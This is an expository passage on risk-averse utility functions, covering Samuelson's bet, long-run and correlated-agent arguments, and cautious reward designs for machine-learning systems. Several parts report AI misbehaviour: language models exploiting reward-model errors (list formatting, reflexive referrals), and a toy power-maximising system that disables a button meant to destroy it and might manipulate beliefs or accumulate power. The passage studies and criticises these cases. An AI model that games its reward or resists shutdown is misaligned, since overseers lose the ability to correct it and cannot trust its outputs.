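| CARA, α = 0.01 | −$36 | −$320 | −$355 |
| Minimum | −$100 | −$900 | −$1,000 |

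The CARA values grow in exact proportion to the number of bets. For independent gambles X and Y,

E[e^(−α(X+Y))] = E[e^(−αX)] · E[e^(−αY)],

so the certainty equivalents add up. A CARA agent that refuses one bet therefore refuses any bundle, and one that accepts a single bet accepts any number. The dividing line is at α = 0.0048. With α = 0.01, the agent would pay about $3,550 to avoid the bundle of 100 that Samuelson's colleague wanted.

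Minimums add up in the same way, because the worst case of two independent gambles is the sum of their worst cases. Samuelson noted that an agent who judges gambles by their worst case would refuse any number of bets, however small the chance of a loss became. Dividing the risk doesn't help either, since a bet of $2 against $1 still has a worst case of −$1.

An agent with logarithmic utility has the reverse of the colleague's preferences, accepting a single bet but rejecting a large enough bundle. At wealth w, it accepts one bet when (w + 200)(w − 100) > w², which simplifies to w > 200. With $1,000 it therefore accepts one bet, and it also accepts a bundle of nine. But ten losses, which have a chance of 1 in 1,024, would leave it with nothing, so it values the bundle of ten no more highly than certain ruin.

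If the same ten bets come one at a time, the agent takes the first and keeps betting unless it loses the first nine, in which case it has $100 left and refuses the tenth. This plan differs from the bundle in only one of 512 histories, but the agent values it as much as a sure gain of $411, while it considers the bundle as bad as losing everything. A designer who uses the logarithm therefore needs to know whether the agent sees each result before committing to the next bet.

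Other risks to its wealth also affect a logarithmic agent's choices. With $250, it accepts one of Samuelson's bets. If a separate fair coin toss is about to raise or lower its wealth by $140, it refuses, because losing both would leave it with only $10. An independent background risk never changes the choices of a CARA agent or a maximin agent, because each values a bundle of independent gambles at the sum of their separate values.

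### Rabin's calibration theorem

Rabin's calibration theorem (2000) shows what follows from refusing a modest bet at every level of wealth, and it also applies to Samuelson's bet. For example, an expected utility maximiser who always refuses Samuelson's bet must also refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000 (Thoma 2019, *Risk aversion and the long run*).

A short argument shows that even an unlimited prize would not be enough. Let D be the utility the agent loses if its wealth falls from w to w − 100.

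- Since the agent refuses the bet at w, a gain of $200 adds at most D. By concavity, the second half of that gain adds at most D/2.
- Since it also refuses at w + 200, the next $200 adds at most D/2, the $200 after that at most D/4, and so on. No prize can add more than 2D.
- Since it refuses at w − 100, where winning would take it to w + 100, falling from there to w − 200 must cost more than D. A loss of $200 therefore costs more than 2D in total.

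Logarithmic utility is again not covered by the theorem, but it can't explain why a person with $50,000 would refuse the bet. With logarithmic utility, that person would value the bet at $49.78, almost its average.

One reply is that people care about changes from a reference point. Suppose an agent gives each dollar lost 2.5 times the weight of a dollar gained. One bet scores ½ · 200 − ½ · 250 = −25. If the agent scores two bets by their combined result, it faces a ¼ chance of losing 200, a ½ chance of gaining 100 and a ¼ chance of gaining 400, for a score of +25. The agent refuses one bet and accepts two, much as Samuelson's colleague did.

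Samuelson anticipated part of this reply. He admitted that someone whose utility function has a kink at their current wealth could refuse even tiny favourable bets, but thought that a gift of one dollar would move them off the kink. It would if the kink stays at a fixed level of wealth, but not if the kink moves with their wealth.

When the reference point moves, an agent's choices depend on whether it scores bets separately or together. If the loss-averse agent scores each of 100 bets separately, it refuses them all and gives up an expected total gain of $5,000. Psychologists call scoring bets separately "narrow framing", and the economists Benartzi and Thaler call the combination of narrow framing and loss aversion "myopic loss aversion". This plausibly describes how people behave, but a designer would need another reason to build it into an agent.

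### The long-run argument against risk aversion

Some philosophers use repetition to argue that an agent should not be risk-averse at all, at least about moral value. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, imagines ten hikers trapped by an avalanche. A rescuer can save four of them for certain or take a 50% chance of saving all ten. Many people would choose to save the four, but nearly everyone would choose the gamble as a policy for many similar avalanches. Over 100 avalanches, the gamble saves 500 people on average, compared with 400 for the certain option, and has only about a 2% chance of saving fewer than 400.

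Zhao does not think that this settles the matter. A risk-averse agent gives bad outcomes extra weight, so a 2% chance can still matter, and a rescuer may face only one avalanche. Zhao therefore considers the whole series of different decisions that an agent makes, or that many agents make together. If the series is long enough, all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer that every choice in it maximize expected value. If an agent's preference about the series should guide each choice within it, the agent should maximize expected value each time.

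The argument assumes that the agent's utility curve applies to the total value of the series and that the results are largely independent. The series must also be long enough given the stakes and the agent's degree of risk aversion, and the agent must have a reason to choose what is best for the whole series.

Utility functions differ greatly in how they respond to repetition, as the avalanche shows. Let v be the total number of people saved.

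| Utility | Choice for one avalanche | Choice for many avalanches |
|---|---|---|
| ln(v + 1) | Save four | Gamble from 5 avalanches on |
| ln(v + 10^(−12)) | Save four | Gamble from 8 avalanches on |
| ln v | Save four | Save four |
| CARA, α = 0.1 | Save four | Save four |
| Minimum | Save four | Save four |
| min(v, 50) | Gamble | Save four from 12 avalanches on |

The plain logarithm never accepts the gamble because there is always some chance of saving nobody, even if only 1 in 2^100. Adding any offset removes this barrier, and making the offset a billion or a trillion times smaller delays the switch only slightly. The capped function switches the other way, from the gamble to the safe option. Twelve safe rescues are certain to save 48 people, so the gamble can add at most 2 more that count under the cap, but it can lose many.

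As the number of avalanches grows, the probability that the gamble will save fewer people than the safe policy shrinks exponentially. Under ln(v + 1), the loss of utility from such a bad run grows far more slowly, so bad runs stop mattering. Under CARA, the weight of a bad run relative to the safe result also grows exponentially, fast enough to offset its falling probability, so the agent never switches to the gamble. This is hard to defend as a view about saving lives. Over 1,000 avalanches, the chance that the gamble saves fewer people is below one in a billion, yet the CARA agent still prefers the safe policy.

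Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* states a general theorem that an agent whose absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with v will, given enough repetitions, prefer the option with the higher expected value. This is too strong. A counterexample is u(v) = v − e^(−0.01v), which has strictly falling absolute risk aversion. An agent with this utility function who starts at v = 0 accepts any bundle of up to 19 of Samuelson's bets, but refuses 20 or more. In the proof, Wilkinson ignores very unlikely losses without checking how quickly their disutility grows.

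The theorem holds for many ordinary utility functions, but it can require many repetitions. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. With u(v) = √v, an agent prefers the riskier option only when the choice is repeated more than 2,500 times, and with ln(v + 1) it takes about 5,060. Even with 10,000 repetitions, the riskier option has only about a 51% chance of curing more people. The logarithmic agent still prefers it because its utility function is nearly straight over the range of likely totals.

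Wilkinson says that 11 repetitions are enough for the rank-dependent rule with r(p) = p² to favor the risky options. This appears to be a mistake, since the rule values 11 risky options at about 1.1 cures and 11 safe ones at 11 cures. The rule switches to the risky options only at around 320,000 repetitions.

Wilkinson concludes that risk aversion still matters over a long run of gambles. Two options with the same expected value but different risks never become equally good to a risk-averse agent. A decision can also have such high stakes that the agent's other decisions do little to bring the agent closer to risk neutrality on that decision. For example, a political leader may decide only once whether to start a war. The correct attitude to risk matters most in such cases.

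### Following a plan

To examine why an agent should choose what is best for the whole series, Thoma considers two ways of handling a sequence of choices. A resolute agent picks the best overall plan and follows it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and makes the best current choice given those predictions.

The difference matters for the rank-dependent agent with r(p) = p², which values 100 of Samuelson's bets together at about $4,005. If it is sophisticated and knows which bet is last, it sees that it will refuse that one, so it will also refuse the one before, and so on back to the first. It would pay up to $4,005 to bind itself to accept them all. A resolute agent accepts them without binding itself, but it then behaves almost as if it were risk-neutral.

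*Risk Aversion and the Long Run* turns this into a dilemma for rank-dependent theories. If agents must consider all the risky choices in their lives together, these theories no longer justify everyday caution, as they were meant to. If agents may choose how many decisions to consider together, the same r can permit almost any behaviour, so it no longer describes a stable attitude to risk. Wilkinson's examples of rare and momentous decisions show that Thoma's reasoning is strongest for small stakes.

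An expected utility maximiser with a fixed utility curve over the total doesn't face this dilemma. The plan it prefers at the start remains the best one whatever happens along the way, so it needs no resolve to stick to it. But it does need to foresee its later choices. The logarithmic agent with $1,000 can safely take the first of ten bets only because it can later refuse the tenth.

### Copies that make the same choice

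Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, extends the argument to an agent who chooses only once. Suppose someone can either save one person from drowning or spin a roulette wheel with a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. If many similar agents elsewhere face similar choices, this person's decision is evidence about theirs. Under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by the probabilities conditional on performing it, the choice is therefore between many safe rescues and many spins. If utility is ln(v + 1), where v is the total number of lives saved, spinning becomes better once there are roughly 700 agents.

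Causal decision theory counts only an act's effects, which do not include the other agents' choices. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for altruistic agents, the existence of correlated decision-makers raises the stakes under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory.

Wilkinson's argument also requires agents to care equally about good results wherever they occur, and to add them up. The correlation between agents can be weak if there are enough of them. Wilkinson notes that several leading cosmological theories imply an infinite universe containing infinitely many agents in the same situation. But adding up infinitely many results creates further problems, and the finite version of the argument is enough to challenge a risk-averse agent.

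Rejecting evidential decision theory doesn't fully restore a logarithmic agent's caution. If other agents' results are independent and count toward the same total, the agent adds its own result to a background of people the others save. Logarithmic utility is almost linear between 10,000 and 10,038, so an agent that expects the others to save 10,000 people prefers the wheel for causal reasons alone. A CARA or maximin agent again ignores the background, so neither version of the argument changes its choice as long as the results are independent.

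### When the copies share a risk

For copies, the weakest premise is that their gambles are independent, because agents similar enough to make the same choice may also make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 copies hold $1,000 each and all take Samuelson's bet. Either each copy tosses its own coin, or a single toss decides all the bets. The table gives the bet's value per copy when the utility function applies to the copies' total wealth.

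| Utility of the total | One copy alone | Separate coins | One shared coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Logarithm | $39 | $49.99 | $39 |
| CARA, α = 0.001 | $39 | $39 | −$99 |
| Minimum | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |

An overall loss is almost impossible with separate coins, but one shared coin gives an even chance of losing $100,000. The shared coin is the original bet with all amounts multiplied by 1,000, which leaves its value per copy unchanged under logarithmic utility but makes it far worse under CARA.

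Partial dependence also limits the benefit of numbers. If every pair of bets has a correlation ρ, the variance of the average gain is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

which never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the average gain is at least $47 however many copies there are, nearly as large as the average gain of $50.

Dependence between bets can also help an agent that learns from the results. Suppose a coin always lands on the same side, but the agent doesn't know which. A CARA agent with α = 0.005 refuses a single Samuelson bet on this coin. But it accepts the first of two, because it can stop after a loss, and a win would make the second bet a sure $200. Samuelson ruled this out by assuming that whoever accepts the sequence must complete it. His theorem also doesn't apply here because, once the agent has seen the first result, the second bet is no longer the one it would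 refuse.

### Local and total risk aversion

Each copy may instead apply the curve to its own small part of the total. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which recommends CARA for AI systems partly because choices under it don't depend on wealth, distinguishes two kinds of copies. Copies that care equally about resources going to any copy are cautious about the total, while copies that care only about their own resources are cautious about their own share.

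When many agents each avoid risk, the group can miss out on large gains. Suppose 1,000 agents with logarithmic utility have $150 each, and each can take one of Samuelson's bets on a separate coin. They all refuse, because a logarithmic agent accepts this bet only if it has more than $200. If they all accepted, the group would gain $50,000 on average, and the chance of an overall loss would be less than one in 10^24. A single logarithmic agent in charge of the full $150,000 would value the 1,000 bets at about $49,940.

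CARA avoids this waste when risks are independent. Local agents with α = 0.001 accept the same independent bets as a central agent with α = 0.001, because the valuations of such bets add up. But if one coin decides every bet, each local agent still accepts its small part, while the central agent would refuse the combined bet. Each of 1,000 local agents would need an α of 1 to match the central agent in this case. By contrast, local and central logarithmic agents agree when one coin decides every bet and all agents start with equal wealth, but they can disagree when each bet has its own coin.

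Any kind of cautious local agent can also miss chances to hedge. Suppose two agents are offered Samuelson's bet on the same coin toss, one on heads and the other on tails. If both accept, one wins $200 and the other loses $100, so together they are certain to gain $100. Even an agent that maximises the minimum of the total accepts the pair of bets. Two agents that each maximise their own minimum refuse, as do two CARA agents with α = 0.01. A designer who wants the group to hedge has to let the agents coordinate and apply the utility curve to their combined result.

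Some local caution is deliberate. *Better difference-making views* describes agents who are risk-averse about the difference they make compared with a default, such as doing nothing. A donor with this attitude might prefer to cure one person of blindness for certain, even though millions of other people's donations have uncertain results. If the donor applied the same utility curve to the total number of people cured, it would be almost straight over the range that one donation can affect. The donor's caution therefore reduces the risk that their own money achieves nothing, which may matter to them, but it barely changes the risk that the world's blind people face.

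## Logarithmic and minimum-like rewards in machine learning

Designers of machine-learning systems have used both logarithmic and minimum-like rewards, usually to stop a system from offsetting a serious failure on one objective with a large success on another. These rewards differ most at low values, where the penalty for a further loss can grow exponentially or stay almost constant.

### Logarithms for gains, exponentials for losses

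An early example comes from Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, a paper for a 2021 workshop. They transform an agent's score x on each objective into

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise,

and add up the results. They call this curve split-function exp-log loss aversion, or SFELLA.

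In their view, an objective might represent a moral theory that has some chance of being correct, or one person's preferences. They therefore wanted the agent to avoid a strongly negative result on any objective. A strict minimum seemed too inflexible because, with dozens of objectives, almost every action makes at least one worse, so an agent that maximises the minimum would usually do nothing. They also wanted doing nothing to score zero, gains to score positively and losses to score negatively.

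SFELLA is CARA utility with α = 1 below zero and ln(x + 1) above zero. The two pieces have the same slope and curvature where they meet, so small losses weigh only slightly more than equal gains. A gain of 0.01 adds 0.00995 and a loss of 0.01 subtracts 0.01005, whereas a gain of 3 adds 1.4 and a loss of 3 subtracts 19.1. SFELLA does not have the logarithm's infinite penalty at x = −1, because it switches to the exponential at zero. The exponential penalty grows faster as losses increase but remains finite for every finite loss.

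An agent with this reward can still accept harm in exchange for a large enough gain.

| Scores on two objectives | Total reward |
|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 2.77 |
| (−1, 50) | 2.21 |
| (−1, 100) | 2.90 |

The agent prefers (3, 3) to (−1, 50), but it prefers (−1, 100) to both. It accepts a score of −1 on the first objective over (3, 3) once the second score exceeds about 88. For a score of −2, the second score must exceed about 9,500, and for −3, about 3 billion. If scores have a realistic maximum, the curve effectively rules out large harms but still allows small ones.

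These trade-offs depend on the units of the scores. Dividing all scores by ten makes the agent accept the same loss once the second score exceeds about 9 in the original units, while multiplying them by ten raises the required score to a number with more than 9,500 digits. Smith and colleagues designed the curve for values mostly between −3 and 3, but the scores in their tests varied much more widely.

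The curve also gives little protection against rare harms, because it was applied to the agent's estimates of expected future reward. A 1% chance of losing 100 has an expected value of −1, so it receives a penalty of 1.72, the same as a certain loss of 1. Applying the curve to each possible outcome and then averaging would give a penalty of about 3 · 10^41. The designer has to choose whether to average before or after applying the curve, as with groups of people.

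### Tests in small grid worlds

Smith and colleagues compared their curve with thresholded lexicographic ordering, which brings a safety score up to a threshold before maximising performance. Hare similarly suggested securing a minimum before maximising utility. The agents learned by trial and error in four simple environments, each with one reward for performance and one for "alignment", which here means leaving the surroundings undisturbed.

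In two of the environments, the agent delivers bottles and has a 10% chance of dropping one when it carries two. Dropped bottles break in one version, but the agent can pick them up again in the other. In Sokoban, the agent must move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner, from which it cannot be retrieved. In Doors, the agent can take a shortcut through doors that it should close behind it.

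The table gives average scores over 5,000 training episodes, with SFELLA first and the lexicographic method second. The scores combine performance and alignment, with one unit of alignment counting the same as 10 to 50 units of performance. In the last two columns, the experimenters multiplied one of the agent's rewards by 100.

| Environment | Original rewards | Performance × 100 | Alignment × 100 |
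|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 5.6 / 2.6 | 5.4 / 2.0 | −4.3 / −0.2 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.4 / 26.4 | 27.1 / 27.4 | 16.4 / 17.0 |
| Sokoban | 11.1 / 10.9 | 10.9 / 9.9 | 3.0 / 10.7 |
| Doors | 4.3 / 4.5 | 4.9 / 4.0 | 3.0 / 2.1 |

SFELLA's advantage was clearest in the breakable bottles environment. It performed well with larger performance rewards but poorly with larger alignment rewards in two of the environments. The formula probably explains this. Multiplying a large gain by 100 adds about ln 100 = 4.6 to its transformed value, whatever the gain's size, so it rarely changes which option is best. But multiplying a loss by 100 multiplies the exponent by 100, which can make a minor disturbance outweigh everything else.

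The logarithm helped distinguish between gains. A version that used 1 − e^(−x) for gains as well as losses could not assign an objective a value above 1, so it treated all large gains as nearly equal. When performance rewards were 100 times larger, its average score fell to −16.3 with breakable bottles and −27.9 in Doors.

These results are modest evidence for SFELLA. By the end of training, the best of the new functions and the lexicographic method performed almost equally well, so they differed mainly in how many mistakes the agents made while learning. That difference matters for a system that learns in the real world, where mistakes do damage. But the tests had only two objectives, and the case for a soft minimum over a strict one depends on what happens with dozens. For such cases, Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a human for help whenever the transformed rewards rule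 out an action it would have chosen by simply adding up the rewards, and it has no other usable plan.

### The probability that an answer is good

A 2024 design uses the logarithm to train language models. Developers often improve such a model by first training a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, then training the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, people prefer answer y to answer z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r(y) is the reward of answer y and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

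Any increasing function of r ranks answers in the same order, but different functions train different language models. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a particular function from a probabilistic goal. They want the trained model to produce answers as the original model would if it were restricted to good ones. If π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, Bayes' theorem gives

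p(y | good) ∝ π₀(y) · p(good | y).

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of weight 1, the best possible result of training on a reward u is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(u(y)).

The two expressions match if u(y) = ln p(good | y). Wang and colleagues count an answer as good if people would prefer it to a reference answer with reward r_ref. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

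u = ln σ(r − r_ref).

To combine several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, they assume that judgements of one quality are independent of judgements of the others once the prompt and answer are fixed. The probability that the answer is good in every respect is then the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is

u = Σ ln σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref).

The logarithm appears in this derivation because the training penalty turns rewards into exponents, and the sum appears because independent probabilities multiply. The derivation assumes no aversion to risk or inequality, but the resulting sum of logarithms still ranks answers as Nash welfare would if each quality's probability of being good were a person's utility.

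The independence assumption fails if two reward models measure nearly the same thing. Suppose a designer adds a reward for courtesy to an existing one for politeness, and people always judge the two alike. If an answer has a 50% chance of being good on both, multiplying the two probabilities counts the same quality twice and gives 25%.

### What the transformation changes

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two answers that have the same total raw reward, although one is more likely than not to be bad in one respect.

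| Answer | Chance of being good on A | Chance of being good on B | Sum of raw rewards | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Unbalanced | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

With the transformed rewards, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8. Improving the unbalanced answer on B could not make it the better one, because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas SFELLA sets no upper limit on gains.

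The transformation also reduces the incentive to pursue very high scores. Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has 99.9%. Training on raw rewards makes the second about ten times more likely relative to the first, though people might barely notice the difference between the two answers. With transformed rewards, the increase is only about 1%.

Far below the reference, however, the reward is almost linear in r.

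| r − r_ref | ln σ(r − r_ref) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10.00 | 1.00 |
| −5 | −5.01 | 0.99 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The function ln σ(t) = −ln(1 + e^(−t)) is exactly the soft minimum of t and 0 with β = 1, a smooth version of the capped utility min(t, 0). The system is therefore nearly risk-neutral far below the reference. It values an even chance of −12 or −4 at −8.01, almost the same as a sure −8. The penalty grows without limit as the probability of a good answer nears zero, but the probability has to shrink by a factor of about 2.7 for each further unit of penalty. An extremely harmful answer therefore gets extra weight only if the reward model gives it an extremely low score.

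Training can also still favour a harmful answer if the alternative is useless. Suppose a refusal has a 50% chance of counting as harmless but only a 2% chance of counting as helpful, for a product of 1%. A dangerous answer with a 5% chance of counting as harmless and a 90% chance of counting as helpful has a product of 4.5%, so training favours it. A designer who wants to prevent this needs a separate limit on harm or a different reference answer.

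### Evidence for log-sigmoid rewards

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model, with reward models trained on public comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, the reference reward was that of a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of rewards for answers to the same prompt, which they estimated from 64 samples.

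A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and a larger version of PaLM 2 evaluated the results. In both evaluations, the transformed reward did better than the raw one, however far training had moved the model from its starting point. It produced fewer answers with very low or suspiciously high rewards. The model also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, two tricks that the reward models scored highly.

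For the combined objective, they compared the transformed sum with weighted sums of the raw rewards, trying nine weights. The transformed sum again did better, including when the model generated up to 191 answers and returned the one with the highest combined reward. This procedure leaves little room for exploiting errors in the reward models, so the improvement probably came from how the rewards were combined. But the larger reward model that served as judge was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors.

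The choice of reference matters as much here as the choice of zero point does for the logarithm of wealth. Applying ln σ with a constant reference of zero gave worse results than using the raw reward. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so a reward of 2 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. The reference also takes the place of a weight, since lowering it for helpfulness makes more answers count as helpful enough and so shifts training toward harmlessness.

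### A soft minimum of human power

More recent work applies a minimum-like function to people instead of objectives. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that an AI system should increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have, without trying to learn which goals they do have. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar objective from axioms.

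The later version starts with C, the probability that a person will reach a given goal if they pursue it, discounted for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum covers all possible goals and ζ is above 1. Someone who can choose among k goals and reach any of them for certain has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ makes reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, is worth zero.

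The system then combines people's power into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum covers all people and ξ is above zero. This is ξ times the soft minimum of their powers with β = ξ ln 2. At ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one of them has only 1 bit, P stays below 1 however powerful the other becomes.

The formula also belongs to the CRRA family. Let X = 2^I be the effective number of options a person has. Then 2^(−ξI) = X^(−ξ), so ranking situations by P is the same as ranking them by the sum of −X^(−ξ). Each term is a CRRA utility over the number of options, with γ = 1 + ξ. When ξ = 1, each term is −1/X. As a function of I, which is measured in bits, the same utility has constant absolute risk aversion, because taking a logarithm turns proportional changes into changes of fixed size.

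### The axioms behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham first require that P depend only on individuals' power, treat everyone alike, vary continuously and rise whenever anyone gains power. They also require, as Moulin does in deriving the CRRA family, that people unaffected by a choice not influence the ranking. The ranking must therefore come from a sum over people of some function f of their power.

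A further condition is that the ranking of situations should not change if every goal takes longer to reach and all capabilities shrink by the same factor. Shrinking every C by the same factor lowers everyone's power by the same number of bits. Adding a constant to everyone's power must therefore leave the ranking unchanged, so f can only be linear or exponential.

The condition that most clearly favours the weak is that adding an all-powerful person should not change P. It requires f to approach zero as power grows without limit, which rules out a linear f and leaves −2^(−ξI), up to a constant factor. Heitzig and Potham also require either a strict form of the Pigou–Dalton principle or that no gain to one person can outweigh certain losses to an equally powerful person. Finally, when there is only one person, power in two independent situations must add up, which gives the outer logarithm.

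The logarithm of the number of options fails the all-powerful-person condition. If it were summed across people, one person with a million bits could make up for many people who had lost all choice. Anyone who thinks such a powerful person should still count for something has a reason to reject the condition, and therefore the formula that depends on it.

### Protecting a person's last choice

The parameter ξ determines how strongly the objective protects people who have little choice. Suppose everyone has one bit, meaning a choice between two certain outcomes, and the system could take away one person's choice to benefit k others. The sum in P starts at (k + 1) · 2^(−ξ). After the change, the person without a choice contributes 1, and the others' contributions can at best approach zero. If k ≤ 2^ξ − 1, the starting sum is at most 1, so no gain to the others can outweigh the loss.

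| ξ | Equivalent γ | Largest group whose gains can never outweigh the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,023 |
| 33 | 34 | 8.6 billion |

At ξ = 1, the value Heitzig and Potham used in 2025, no gain to one other person can outweigh the loss of someone's last choice, but gains to two others can. If one person goes from two options to one while two others each go from two to five, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.4, so P rises. A designer would need a ξ of about 33 to prevent gains to the rest of humanity from outweighing one person's loss, and the objective would then behave very much like the minimum.

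No value of ξ stops the system from taking away one person's last choice to give choices to someone who has none. The system would always reduce one person's options from two to one if this raised another person's from one to three. Because the rule treats people alike, this change is equivalent to raising the first person's options from two to three and leaving the second person with one.

At ξ = 1, the trade-offs are mild for people with many options. When k is large, taking one option from someone who has k requires giving at least two to another person who has k, or at least five to someone who has 2k.

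The axioms require every state of the world to satisfy at least one possible goal, so X is never below 1. This keeps −1/X from falling without limit, as it would if X could approach zero. Losing all choice therefore carries a finite penalty, and a designer who wants the system to treat death as worse than having no choice must add this separately.

The designer must also decide whether the dead stay in the sum. Suppose two people have one bit each and ξ = 1, so P = 0. If one dies and is removed from the sum, P rises to 1, and the system would count the death as an improvement. If the dead person stays in the sum with zero bits, P falls to −0.58. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that very large applications will probably raise questions of population ethics and of who counts as human.

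### What the power objective would do

The full objective uses further exponents to combine P over time and over possible futures. The axioms permit cautious, neutral and risk-seeking forms of these combinations, so the objective's aversion to uncertainty comes from Heitzig and Potham's choice of the cautious forms.

They prove some consequences in toy models. If a person gives a wrong order 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%, the system should ask for one confirmation before acting. In another model, the system usually lets a person pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently reduce the person's power. Disabling that button would strike many people as a serious flaw in a safety proposal. They also hypothesize, without formal proof, that the system would share resources fairly and follow social norms, and they warn that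 it might manipulate what people believe about each other or gain more power for itself than it gives to people.

Experimental evidence is limited. The 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham reports a grid world in which a locked door separates a person from part of the grid. In all five training runs, the system learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that increasing someone's options can produce helpful behaviour in a simple case. However, the grid contained only one person, so the experiment did not test the soft minimum over people. The formula protects a person's last choice, but the 2026 paper contains no experiments, and nobody has yet demonstrated this protection in a trained system.

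### The worst reward model and the worst-off group

Another way to build caution into training is to leave each reward model's scores unchanged and train on the minimum across several models. By 2023, researchers were training ensembles of reward models to stop language models from exploiting the errors of any single one. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 4, 5 and 9, and another answer 5, 5 and 6. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum, so training on the minimum favours the second, which is sensible if the 9 is a mistake.

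Taking the minimum does not protect against errors that all the models share. If all three models overrate lists by 3 points, the minimum also rises by 3. The title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and others, which Wang and colleagues cite, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, learns a separate reward for each group of people who want different things from a language model, then trains the model to raise the lowest expected reward among the groups. If 90% of users would get 8 from one model and the rest would get 2, the average is 7.4. A model that gives the groups 6 and 5 averages 5.9, but the method ranks it higher because its minimum is 5 rather than 2. Because the method averages within each group first, it can still leave an individual badly served if their group does well overall. It also needs a common zero for the groups'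 rewards, which comparisons between answers do not provide.

### Training against an uncertain objective

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the minimum over rewards. A designer has an estimate of the right objective but knows that it may be wrong, and so trains the system for the worst objective within a given distance of the estimate. This resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, with a set of objectives in place of a set of probability models.

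The size of the set determines how cautious the system is. Suppose policy A produces 10 units of output and 2 of harm, while policy B produces 7 and 0.5. The designer estimates that a unit of harm cancels 1.5 units of output, which gives A a score of 7 and B 6.25. If the estimate could be off by 0.3, the worst case is 1.8, and A still scores higher, 6.4 to 6.1. If it could be off by 1, the worst case is 2.5, and B scores higher, 5.75 to 5. The method protects against undervaluing harm only up to the highest value in the designer's set.

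Liu and colleagues show that training with limits on average harm is a special case. The uncertain parameters here are the penalties for exceeding each limit, and in the worst case, a penalty is as large as the set allows whenever the system exceeds the limit. As with IPO, a limit on the average still permits rare disasters.

Their algorithm alternates between finding the worst objective and improving the policy against it. For the better-behaved class of objectives, they prove that it approaches a point where small changes to the policy bring no further improvement, though this need not be the best policy overall. The error bound is proportional to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. They also ran the algorithm on a safety task for language models and report that it converged as the theory predicts. This is evidence that the training works,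 but not that the chosen set of objectives is the right one.

### Training on the worst answers

A language model can have a good average reward and still occasionally give a terrible answer. Risk-averse fine-tuning, introduced in 2024, therefore maximises the conditional value at risk, the average reward of the worst fraction q of a model's answers to each prompt. Suppose one model's answers to a prompt have a reward of 10 99% of the time and −50 otherwise, while another model's answers always have a reward of 8. The first model has the higher average reward, 9.4, but when q is 1%, its conditional value at risk is −50, compared with 8 for the second.

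| Fraction q | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.4 | 8 |
| 30% | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | 4 | 8 |
| 1% | −50 | 8 |

The second model is better for any q below 30%. A small q suits medical advice, where one terrible answer can do great damage, while a larger q suits creative writing, where too much caution makes answers dull.

The 2024 method requires a separate model for each q. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead train one model that takes q as an input, so the user can choose q after training. During training they vary q at random, and a second, smaller network learns to predict the reward below which an answer belongs to the worst fraction. They also show that if the model's score is within ε of the best possible at each trained value of q, and neighbouring trained values are at most h apart, then its score is within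 ε + 2Lh of the best possible throughout the range, where L is a constant.

They tested the method on models with 70 million, 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters, and reported that a single adjustable model performed about as well as models trained separately for each q. Feeding q into the model's parameters worked more reliably than stating it in the prompt. These models are small by current standards, and rare failures may be harder to find in larger ones.

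Training with very small values of q also requires many samples. With q = 1%, a sample of 100 answers contains on average one from the worst 1%, and has a 37% chance of containing none. The algorithm multiplies the influence of each answer from the worst 1% by 100, so the training signal is noisy as well as rare.

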